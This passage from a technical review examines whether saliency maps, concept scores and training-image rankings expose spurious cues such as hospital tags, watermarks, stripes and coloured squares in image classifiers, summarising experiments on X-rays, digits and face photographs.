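Both positions have difficulties. Checking one feature at a time for an association with the label overlooks features that are informative only in combination. In the *XAI-TRIS* task with two signs, for example, each shape is added and subtracted equally often in both classes, so no single pixel predicts the class. A strict reading of the association property would forbid marking either shape, although together they determine the label. The study avoids this by also accepting features connected to the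 label by construction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that interactions can create information that no variable has on its own. This also applies to the suppressor, because pixel 2 reveals the label once pixel 1 is known to be 0.

Removing one part at a time misses features that can replace each other, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out. It can also give misleading results when the altered picture is unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this with their hand-set colour-counting network, for which they knew the correct pixels. They ranked explanation methods twice, once by agreement with those pixels and once by Insertion, a common test that adds pixels back in order of importance. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 means the same order. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlation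 fell to 0.02.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples. A rejected borrower needs to know what would change the program's output, whereas a biologist wants to learn which genes are associated with a disease. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, saying that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates importance from the data and the predictions without access to the model, so it can only be true to the data.

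An explanation method that uses the data can still give credit to a suppressor. One version of SHAP estimates a missing pixel from the values that usually occur with the known pixels. In picture B, the label can't be inferred from either pixel alone but can be from both together, so this version divides the output of −1 equally between them.

### What counts as a false alarm

The two standards agree about many maps and disagree about others.

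| What the map marks | If only features associated with the label may be marked | If everything the model uses should be marked |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2, which the classifier subtracts | False alarm | Correct |
| The letter, under the both-boxes rule | False alarm | False alarm |
| The letter B beside a large box, under the rule that uses the letter only if there is no large box | Not a false alarm | False alarm |
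| Either shape in the task with two signs | False alarm if each pixel is judged alone | Correct if the model uses it |

Most methods in SMERF did worst on the case in the third row. Over the whole training set, 75% of pictures with a B were positive, compared with 25% of those with an A, so the letter is associated with the label. But the letter has no effect on the answer when there is a large box. A map that wrongly highlights the letter in such a picture would still satisfy the association property, which Haufe and colleagues present only as a minimum requirement.

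An injected cue predicts the label and the cued model relies on it, so a good map should mark the cue whether the standard is what predicts the label or what the model uses. The two standards can disagree about the rest of the map, especially when a network uses the area around the cue to detect it.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues, who ran the 2026 watermark study, trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. For one group of networks, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. These networks' score for ranking the two classes fell from 97 to 64 when brightness no longer predicted the label, which showed that they had learned to use brightness. The researchers trained other networks on pictures with unaltered brightness, or with changes that were equally common in both classes. For four of the five explanation methods, the share of attribution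 on the lightness channel rose with the brightness of the test picture and hardly depended on how the network had been trained. The maps from these four methods were wrong by both standards, because they tracked neither what predicted the label nor what the networks had learned.

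## Tags, stripes and blur on X-rays when the inspector does not know the cue

The experimenters who used watermarks, letters and tetrominoes knew the cue and could check each map against it. An engineer inspecting a finished classifier does not know where to look or whether there is a cue to find. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, concept scores and training-image rankings would reveal to such an engineer that a network for grading knee arthritis relied on a hospital tag.

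### Three cues and a score for reliance

The images were hand X-rays sorted into five stages from infancy to post-puberty, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The training sets included 12,282 hands and 5,778 knees. The cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked one class, such as pre-puberty for the hands. Adebayo and colleagues trained small six-layer networks and ResNet-50s. For each condition, they trained five networks from different starting weights.

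They measured reliance with the spurious score. It takes clean images that the network places in some class other than the cue's class j, adds the cue to them, and counts how many switch to j:

spurious score = P(answer with the cue = j, given that the answer without it ≠ j)

Suppose an engineer has 250 clean hand X-rays, and the network classifies 50 of them as pre-puberty. If adding the tag switches 180 of the other 200 to pre-puberty, the score is 180/200 = 0.90. A network counts as cued if its score is above 0.85, and as clean only if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The study leaves out networks in between, so it covers heavy reliance on a cue but cannot show how explanations behave when a tag changes the network's prediction a third of the time.

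The score is a stricter check than accuracy on empty backgrounds, because the tag has to override whatever the bones indicate. But a network that scores 0.90 still needs the bones to tell the other four stages apart, since no tag helps it do so. On an X-ray without a tag, a cued network may therefore use much the same anatomy as a clean one.

### The three measures

Each measure compares explanations from two of the four combinations of model and image, or compares an explanation with an ideal map that marks only the cue. For saliency maps, the comparison uses structural similarity (SSIM).

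| Measure | This explanation | Compared with | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Cued model, cued image | Ideal map | High |
| Cause for concern | Cued model, clean image | Clean model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Clean model, cued image | Cued model, same image | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Clean model, cued image | Ideal map | Low |

The known-signal detection measure applies to an engineer who suspects the tag and picks an X-ray that has one. The cause for concern measure applies to an engineer who has only X-rays without tags. In that case, matching maps give no warning. The false alarm measure and its variant in the last row apply to an engineer who might reject a sound network because its map highlights a tag the network does not use.

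### Tags: the maps highlight them in clean models too

Adebayo and colleagues tested four saliency methods. Each cell below gives the average similarity for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
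| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the known-signal scores that the methods can detect a visible tag if the engineer already suspects it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest but also produced the most false alarms. The results for stripes were similar.

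The known-signal scores look less impressive beside those in the last column, where the network does not use the tag. For SmoothGrad on knees, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.49 with a cued network and 0.48 with a clean one. For the gradient method on dogs, the clean network's maps were closer to the ideal than the cued network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. The largest gap was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. Much of the apparent success therefore does not depend on what the network learned. Consistent with this, Clark and colleagues later found that maps highlight conspicuous watermarks in any network.

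SSIM may account for some of this. The ideal map is dark everywhere except at the tag, and SSIM averages over the whole image, so the empty area raises the score of any mostly dark map. The share of attribution inside the tag would have been a more direct measure.

### What weak similarity on clean images means

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag the engineer does not know about, but their cause-for-concern scores give this claim little support. They define a high score as meaning that a method is unlikely to alert anyone. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity, or barely above it, on the paper's scale. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps that were clearly alike, and its maps change little whatever a network has learned.

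A low similarity score between the maps of a cued and a clean network doesn't show that an engineer would notice something. Two clean networks with different starting weights may also produce maps with a similarity of 0.35, in which case the difference between the cued and clean networks would be ordinary variation. Comparing the five clean networks with one another would have shown how much their maps vary. The engineer also has only one network and no clean twin to compare it with, and a map can differ greatly from the twin's and still look reasonable.

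High similarity could even be correct. If a cued network uses the same bones as a clean network to assess an untagged late-puberty hand, faithful maps of the two networks should match, and the measure would wrongly penalise the method that produced them.

The measure also assumes that the engineer never sees a cued image, which becomes less likely as the cue becomes more common. If a fifth of a hospital's X-rays have the tag, the chance that ten randomly chosen X-rays all lack it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If only 2% have it, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. When the cue is common, the engineer will probably see it but must still recognise it as a problem, and finding out whether engineers do so requires a test with people.

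### Blur

The methods did much worse on the blurred background. Known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and dataset, so the maps hardly resembled the ideal even when the experimenters knew what to look for. The cause-for-concern scores were also lower than for the tag in most cases, ranging from 0.22 to 0.38 excluding Guided Backpropagation. These lower scores imply that the blur should be easier to notice than the tag, which is another reason to doubt that the measure reflects what people would see.

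The low known-signal scores somewhat overstate the failure, because the ideal map, like the strict mask for bamboo, assumes that the network uses the entire background. The size of the failure is also uncertain. The table supporting the paper's main conclusion lists similarities of 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays, but an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

Even a perfect map would have trouble conveying blur, because it can mark the background but cannot show whether the network uses the background's sharpness, brightness or contents. Real medical images contain cues that are even harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) lists the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and the hospital where an X-ray was taken among the features that networks have exploited. It also cites work in which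 networks predicted patients' race from medical images in which human experts could see no sign of it.

### Concept scores and training images

TCAV scores a concept that the user names, so the user must start with the right one. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used the parts that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the wrist, and the two bones of the forearm. A radiologist marked these parts, and each concept had 325 example images. The researchers then added the cues as concepts and used a statistical test to compare the scores of cued and clean networks.

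TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It failed on blur even when they tested for it. When they compared only anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between cued and clean networks for any cue. An engineer who tested only for finger joints would therefore get no warning of the tag. However, this does not prove that there was no difference, and other anatomical concepts might have shown one.

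An automatic search for concepts could remove the need to guess the cue. ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. If the tag never becomes a separate segment, ACE cannot include it among the candidates.

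The training-image ranking used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image t would change if training image i had slightly more weight:

influence = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇L(i) describes how the loss on image i changes with the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into a change of weights. Multiplying by ∇L(t) gives the effect on the test image's loss. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation and is unreliable for deep networks, the experimenters applied it to a simpler linear model that approximated each network. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the networks.

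For a test image with the tag, a cued network's ranking of influential training images contained a larger share of tagged images. An engineer who knew about the tag could see this, but one who didn't might conclude that the network was working well, because a common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. If the ten most influential images for a tagged pre-puberty hand are all tagged pre-puberty hands, the network scores 10 out of 10 because it relies on the tag.

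Adebayo and colleagues therefore give advice for engineers who already suspect a particular cue. To confirm the suspicion, the engineer should choose images that contain the cue and, when using saliency maps or concept scores, explain the output for the class that the cue predicts.

### The blinded study

To test what people notice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The experimenters told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible misleading cues. Participants saw predictions alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or training-image rankings. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network, on the 2020 study's scale, where 5 means "definitely". The table gives the medians.

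| What participants saw | Uninformed: clean network | Uninformed: cued network | Informed: clean network | Informed: cued network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| With SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| With TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| With training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the cued network. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. This fits how TCAV works, since a person who knows the cue can look for its score directly.

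The explanations had some effect on participants who did not know the cue. With each of the three methods, the median rating for the cued network was 3, compared with 4 for predictions alone, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean network's median stayed at 4, so participants rated the two networks differently. The training-image ranking lowered the rating of both networks equally, which suggests that it made participants more cautious in general. The conclusion that the methods are ineffective therefore depends on treating a neutral 3 as a failure. That is reasonable if the question is whether anyone would stop the network's release, but too harsh if a doubtful reviewer would order more tests.

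Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a rating for deployment is only indirect evidence that someone has found the cue. Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the cued network above the clean one, so a one-point difference is hard to interpret.

### A classifier that inspects the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown cue that people overlook. They replaced the human inspector with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a cued or a clean network. The EDS is this classifier's accuracy. If the classifier judges 600 explanations, half from each kind of network, and gets 480 right, the EDS is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

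For each cue, the researchers trained 100 cued and 100 clean networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. This design provides the baseline missing from the cause-for-concern measure. If the classifier can tell cued from clean networks that were not in its training set, it cannot be relying on the quirks of individual networks, so the two kinds must produce systematically different explanations.

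The score has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of cued and clean examples, the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach, in bits, is

lowest loss = 1 − JS

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets of explanations differ. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were too weak for their loss to estimate it reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. A low EDS may therefore be due to a weak classifier rather than a lack of information in the explanations.

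The images came from two artificial collections, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered three-dimensional scenes). The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The hardest images for the classifier should be those that lack the cue and belong to a class the cue does not predict. The table gives the EDS for these images in the order square, stripe, noise.

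| Kind of explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 0.59, 0.69, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 |
| Training-image ranking | 0.86, 0.83, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.84, 0.65 |
| Concepts extracted from the network's activations | 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5, and on 3dshapes the classifier could almost always identify a cued network from a map of an unrelated image. The maps scored even higher on clean images of the class that the cue predicts, at 0.84 to 0.90 on dSprites and at least 0.99 on 3dshapes.

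Cardozo and colleagues also tested the measures of Adebayo and colleagues on artificial explanations, comparing ideal maps, which marked exactly the right pixels, with pure noise. Known-signal detection was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and cause for concern was 0.991 and 0.996. The EDS separated them clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, which may be why random images scored near zero in the X-ray study and near one here. A similarity score therefore means little without a score for random maps computed in the same way.

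### Information that a person cannot see

An engineer may be unable to find the cue even when the EDS is perfect. The classifier is trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, whereas the engineer has one network and no labels. If the maps of cued networks are always very slightly brighter in some region, a classifier can use this difference to reach 100%, even if the maps look the same to a person. Cardozo and colleagues report that the 3dshapes maps show no obvious sign that a person could use, although they did not test this with participants.

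The classifier's output is also less useful than a finding about the cue, because it shows only that a network resembles the cued networks in the training set, not what the network relies on. That resemblance may not come directly from the cue. A network that learned to recognise one class by a stripe may also have learned different features for the other classes, and the maps could reflect those features.

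The word "unknown" in the study's title also needs qualification. The experimenters trained a separate classifier for each cue, using networks with that cue. The classifier did not need the cue in the image, but it was trained on examples of how the cue changes a network's explanations. A stricter test would train the classifier on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a stripe. If it still succeeded, developers could build a general detector. Otherwise, they could only screen for cues they had thought of in advance, and for those it is simpler to add the cue to some images and compute the spurious score.

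### Chest X-rays with more favourable results

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They added one of three cues to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that covered part of the lower image. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so accuracy could not reveal whether a network relied on it.

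They scored the explanations with two measures. Confounder sensitivity is the fraction of cue pixels among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution:

confounder sensitivity = (cue pixels in the top 10%) / (all cue pixels)

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.1. The other measure is the correlation between an X-ray's explanations with and without the cue, which should be low if the cue changes the diagnosis. Both measures use only X-rays whose diagnosis flips when the experimenters add or remove the cue.

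SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP detected tags extremely well but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches, which can cover a compact tag more easily than a thin line. Attri-Net is a classifier with a built-in explanation. For each disease, it maps how the X-ray would have to change to get the opposite diagnosis, then computes the diagnosis from that map with a simple linear rule. It was the only method that marked the bright lines in a form people could easily interpret. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the cue.

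This last comparison is not entirely clear. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero for networks that never saw the cue in training, but they score only X-rays whose diagnosis flips. If a tag flips such a network's diagnosis, the tag affected its output on that X-ray, and a map that marks the tag may be faithful.

Sun and colleagues disagree with Adebayo and colleagues mostly because the two groups asked different questions and tested different methods. Both studies tested only one method in common, Guided Backpropagation, and in both it responded to cues that the network did not rely on. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study did not include SHAP, which did best on the chest X-rays. Sun and colleagues scored only images on which the cue decided the diagnosis, and selecting those images requires knowing the cue. Their results show that some methods can mark a decisive cue on an image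 that contains it, but not that a radiologist who had never heard of the tag would notice it. Sun and colleagues call for tests with people.

A developer who already knows the cue can also detect reliance on it without explanations. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which tests a training method for reducing reliance, adds squares and noise to chest X-rays and skin images. The cues predict the label in the training data but are equally common in both classes of the test data, so a network that depends on them has lower test accuracy.

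### Explanations of a whole class

Explaining what a classifier has learned about a class can help an uninformed inspector, who then doesn't have to come across the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) gives an example from a network trained on chest X-rays with the tag "CXR-ROOM1" on positive cases of cardiomegaly. The network produces a typical map for each disease, and the letters of the tag were readable in the map for cardiomegaly. They also appeared faintly in the map for oedema, which often occurs together with an enlarged heart. An inspector with no prior suspicion of the tag could have read it in these maps, but the paper reports no test with uninformed people.

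The design does not guarantee that every cue will be this legible. The linear rule can use only what is in the map, but a neural network produces the map and could in principle detect a tag and mark the heart instead. In any case, the text would be easier to notice than a slight change in brightness.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* instead looks for groups of images that a network processes unusually. The study added cues to a small part of the images in one class, then checked whether the network relied on a cue by adding it to every test image.

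| Images and cue | Share of one class with the cue in training | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the cue on every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle as in a microscope view | 20% | ResNet-50 | 87% | 28% |
| | | Vision transformer | 81% | 27% |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 10% | ResNet-50 | 97% | 60% |
| | | Vision transformer | 93% | 42% |
| Chest X-rays, increased brightness | 10% | ResNet-50 | 81% | 42% |
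| | | Vision transformer | 80% | 25% |

A cue in just a tenth of one class was enough to make the models rely on it heavily, and newer vision transformers were no safer than the older design. The study also added constant noise to the first second of one channel in heart recordings. Overall accuracy, averaged over many diseases, fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false positive rate for the affected disease rose from 0% to 43%.

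To find the cues, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each unit in a network contributed to each output. They compared these contributions across all the images of one class and plotted images with similar patterns close together. A group far from the rest suggests that the network processes those images differently, and a person then checks what they have in common. The researchers also grouped the network's units in the same way, and neither procedure requires anyone to name a cue in advance.

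Each injected cue turned up in at least one analysis, but no single analysis found them all. The brightness change was visible in the groups of images but not in the pictures of what individual units respond to. The noise in the heart recordings affected half of its class, so the affected recordings did not look like outliers. Another method, PCX, which sorts explanations into a few typical patterns, found a pattern based on the noise that covered exactly half the test data. For the vision transformer on endoscopy images, however, PCX found only patterns that differed in clinically valid features.

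The black circle is also a real example of a network using only part of a cue. The convolutional networks responded to the circle's border and not to the whole dark area, so the maps overlapped little with the cue region. The researchers could explain the low score because they looked at the maps, but in an automatic ranking it would have counted as a failure.

These analyses come closer to finding an unknown cue than a saliency map of one image does, but the researchers knew which cue they had added and to which class. Such knowledge makes a suspicious group easier to recognise. Medical expertise also matters, because an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease.

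The analyses also depend on relevance maps. Clark and colleagues warn that any procedure built on such maps may share their tendency to respond to conspicuous features. Images with a timestamp might therefore form their own group even when the network is clean. Testing this would require showing cued images to a clean network and repeating the grouping. The same concern applies to tests that insert artificial lesions into scans, because a lesion that stands out may make an explanation method look better than it is. Clark and colleagues recommend cues that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings.

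*ICON decomposition* (2026) includes a related check for false alarms in concept-based methods. The experimenters trained a network on skin images with a microscope mark on 40% of the melanomas. They then tested whether the network relied on a timestamp, which no training image had contained. In the test images, the timestamp often appeared with the microscope mark, so a method that examines one concept at a time could wrongly attribute the mark's effect to the timestamp. The early layers of a network also encode a mark simply because it is in the image, so finding a concept in the activations does not show that the network uses it.

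Concept methods have begun to find cues that no experimenter injected. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), the researchers asked a model that processes images and text to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the top-ranked concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These are signs that a doctor already considered the patient ill, so it is plausible that the model relies on them, but a high rank alone does not prove that it does.

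## Digits with coloured squares: comparing saliency maps with human masks

Someone who doesn't know what cue a network might be using can often still say which part of an image should matter. For a handwritten digit it is the digit itself, and for a smile it is mostly the mouth. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) uses this knowledge to test a network without naming the cue first. It compares the network's saliency maps with human masks over a whole dataset and reports the average overlap, which it calls explanation alignment. A low average suggests that the network relies on something outside the masks.

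### The average overlap

For each picture, Bang and colleagues compute an overlap A in one of two ways. One is the IoU between the map and the human mask. The other is the pointing game without its 15-pixel margin, where a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0. Over N pictures, the explanation alignment is

EA = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

If three pictures have IoUs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the network's IoU score is their mean, 0.3. If the top pixel lies on the mask in two of the three, the network scores 67% on the pointing game.

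To compute the IoU for plain gradient maps, Bang and colleagues keep the pixels that are more than one standard deviation above the map's average. They chose this cut-off by looking at maps. A cut-off at the average left broad, unfocused regions, and one at two standard deviations above it sometimes left too little to score. For Grad-CAM, they keep everything above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A square that gives away the digit

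The main experiment adapts Decoy MNIST, a test that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They put a grey swatch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the digit y determined the swatch's brightness:

brightness = 255 − 25y

In the training images, a 0 came with a white swatch (255) and a 9 with a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the swatch's brightness was random. On ordinary digits, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. With the swatches, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. When the network mistook a 7 for a 3, both the gradient map and LIME highlighted the swatch.

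Ross and colleagues showed such maps for individual digits, whereas Bang and colleagues scored them over the whole test set. Bang's group put a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of each picture, red for 0, orange for 1 and so on. They trained one small network on these pictures and another on pictures with randomly coloured squares. The networks' accuracy on random colours confirms that the first is the cued network and the second is the clean one.

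| | Clean network | Cued network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Top pixel on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

An inspector who saw only the first row would choose the cued network. The digit scores, computed on the same test pictures with matching colours, already show that the cued network's maps highlight the wrong area. Bang and colleagues then computed scores for the square on pictures with random colours, using the square as the mask, which requires knowing the cue.

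The low IoU for the square is compatible with the 93.7%. For example, a map that marks 20 of the square's 25 pixels and 65 pixels elsewhere has an IoU of 20/90, or 0.222.

The clean network's zero is perhaps the most informative number in the table. The coloured square is as conspicuous as the watermark that Clark and colleagues found highlighted even in the maps of clean networks. But they did not test the plain gradient, and their cued networks relied on the watermark much less than the cued network here relies on the square. The digit experiment is good evidence that plain gradients can expose heavy reliance on an isolated mark, but it does not show how well they would work for a weak cue in a photograph.

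### Why the clean network misses three digits in ten

In about 30% of pictures, the clean network's top pixel was not on the digit. It was probably on the black background, since the top pixel never fell on the square in the other test set. The network classified 98.1% of the pictures correctly, so it was almost certainly using the digits.

Some of these misses may be correct explanations. Ross and colleagues noticed that gradient maps sometimes highlight black pixels beside a digit, where an extra stroke would turn it into another digit. Two short strokes on the left of a 3 make it an 8, so a network that distinguishes the two has to detect whether those places are empty. The human mask contains only the bright pixels of the digit, so such a map counts as a miss.

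Other misses may be errors in the map. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) describes a fault called feature leakage, in which a gradient map highlights places that are informative in other pictures of the dataset but not in this one. In its experiments, each picture had two blocks, and only one contained the informative feature. The gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the other block, because the feature appeared there in other pictures.

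A sound network therefore scores about 69.9% in this test, which nobody could have known in advance. The score is much easier to interpret when comparing two networks than when judging one on its own.

Scores from different versions of the digit test are not comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a square in all four corners, and accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.5%, a smaller drop than in the original test. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), "Decoy-MNIST" means a digit beside a simple coloured feature, and the two swap places at random. That paper attributes its disagreement with an earlier study to this difference in design. The digits are still useful as a basic check. For example, the method in *H-Sets* (2026) builds its explanations from segments outlined by another model. This might have prevented it from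 marking a meaningless patch, but it did mark the patch on decoy digits.

### Smiles and hair colour

Bang and colleagues then injected a cue by selecting photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. The researchers exaggerated this to a ratio of 100 to 1 in the training set and 10 to 1 in the test set. They trained one ResNet-50 to detect smiles on the biased training set and another on a balanced set. The human mask marked the mouth, and Grad-CAM produced the saliency maps.

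| | Balanced training | 100:1 training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10:1 test set | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Top pixel on the mouth | 26.3% | 0% |
| IoU with the mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

The network trained on the 100:1 data was right only 15.0% and 47.0% of the time on the two rare combinations of hair and expression, so it clearly relied on hair colour. Its maps never peaked on the mouth. The balanced network's maps did so more often, as expected, but still missed the mouth in 73.7% of photographs, often marking cheeks and eyes. Bang and colleagues reasonably reply that people also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes.

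The difficulty is clearer in their next experiment, in which they trained three more networks on the balanced photographs and compared their saliency maps with masks of several parts of the face.

| Network | Accuracy | Top pixel on the mouth | Top pixel on the nose | Top pixel on the hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

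Network B learned from balanced data, yet it scores almost the same for the mouth as the network that relied on hair. The two experiments used different annotations for the mouth masks, but that can hardly explain the fall from 84.0% for A to 0.2% for B. An inspector who used only the mouth mask would reject B, quite possibly wrongly. A mask of all the facial skin might instead let a biased network pass. All three networks score over 99% on it, and a network that relied on hair colour might also do well, because some of the maps in the first experiment highlighted an eyebrow.

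Bang and colleagues conclude that A relies on the mouth, B on the nose and C on both. The maps alone do not establish this, and covering the mouth in some photographs would have tested it directly. Bang and colleagues also suggest choosing a network that uses other features if people may be wearing face masks, but a mask would also cover the nose.

### A comparison of 195 networks

To see what else affects the score, Bang and colleagues computed it for 195 networks trained on ImageNet, taking the boxes annotators drew around the objects as human masks. They used plain gradients for all 195 and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers.

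The average IoU depended heavily on the explanation method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers tended to score lower than other networks, which Bang and colleagues attribute to the blocky gradient maps that result from cutting the picture into patches. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, since the two ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902.

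High accuracy did not imply high alignment. Three convolutional networks with accuracies of 81% to 82% had IoUs of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. The top pixel fell inside the box in 78% of pictures for a small MobileNet with 63% accuracy, but in only 45% for a ResNeSt with 85% accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that the size of the boxes helped the MobileNet, whose maps were not especially focused. Large boxes also contain background, so a network that recognised dogs by the grass between their legs could score well.

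The score also did not predict how well a network would adapt to new pictures. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each network's features, using one example per class from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. They found no correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the network's alignment. They point out that CIFAR-100 may be too simple a test, because most of its pictures show a single object.

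The gap between accuracy and agreement with people remains even with more careful human masks. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and human agreement in three datasets that record what people find important in a picture. In one of these, the average map is brightest in the middle, so a method that always marks the centre would get some credit, as in the pointing game.

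### Can the cue really stay unknown?

Bang and colleagues say the main advantage of their score is that nobody has to suspect a cue beforehand. The digit experiment partly supports this, but the score can reveal an unknown cue only under certain conditions.

The test pictures normally have to contain the cue for the maps to reveal it. They probably will if they come from the same source as the training pictures, unless someone has cleaned them. A cue with a fixed position can be an exception. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learns that a white square in the corner means "automobile". The top pixel falls on the square in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. When the square is removed, the top pixel still falls in that corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. Such maps may be faithful, as with the absent watermarks,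 and they would lower the overlap with the object. A tag whose position varies from picture to picture would leave no such trace when absent.

The comparison also requires the cue to lie outside the human mask. Bang and colleagues mention a network that recognises apples only by their red colour. Its saliency maps would fall on the apple and score highly, even though the network would fail on green apples. If the digits themselves had been coloured, the network trained with the colour cue could have scored as well as the one trained without it.

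The saliency map must also be faithful. This condition is the least likely to hold, because saliency maps did little to help uninformed people notice tags and blur.

Even if all this holds, the inspector needs a baseline for the score. The 69.9% came from a network trained on randomly coloured squares, which the researchers could make only because they knew about the colours. An inspector who doesn't know the cue will probably compare several networks trained on the same flawed data, and all of them may score equally low. A score as extreme as 4.8% might still raise suspicion, but 26.3%, the score of the sound smile network, would be very hard to judge.

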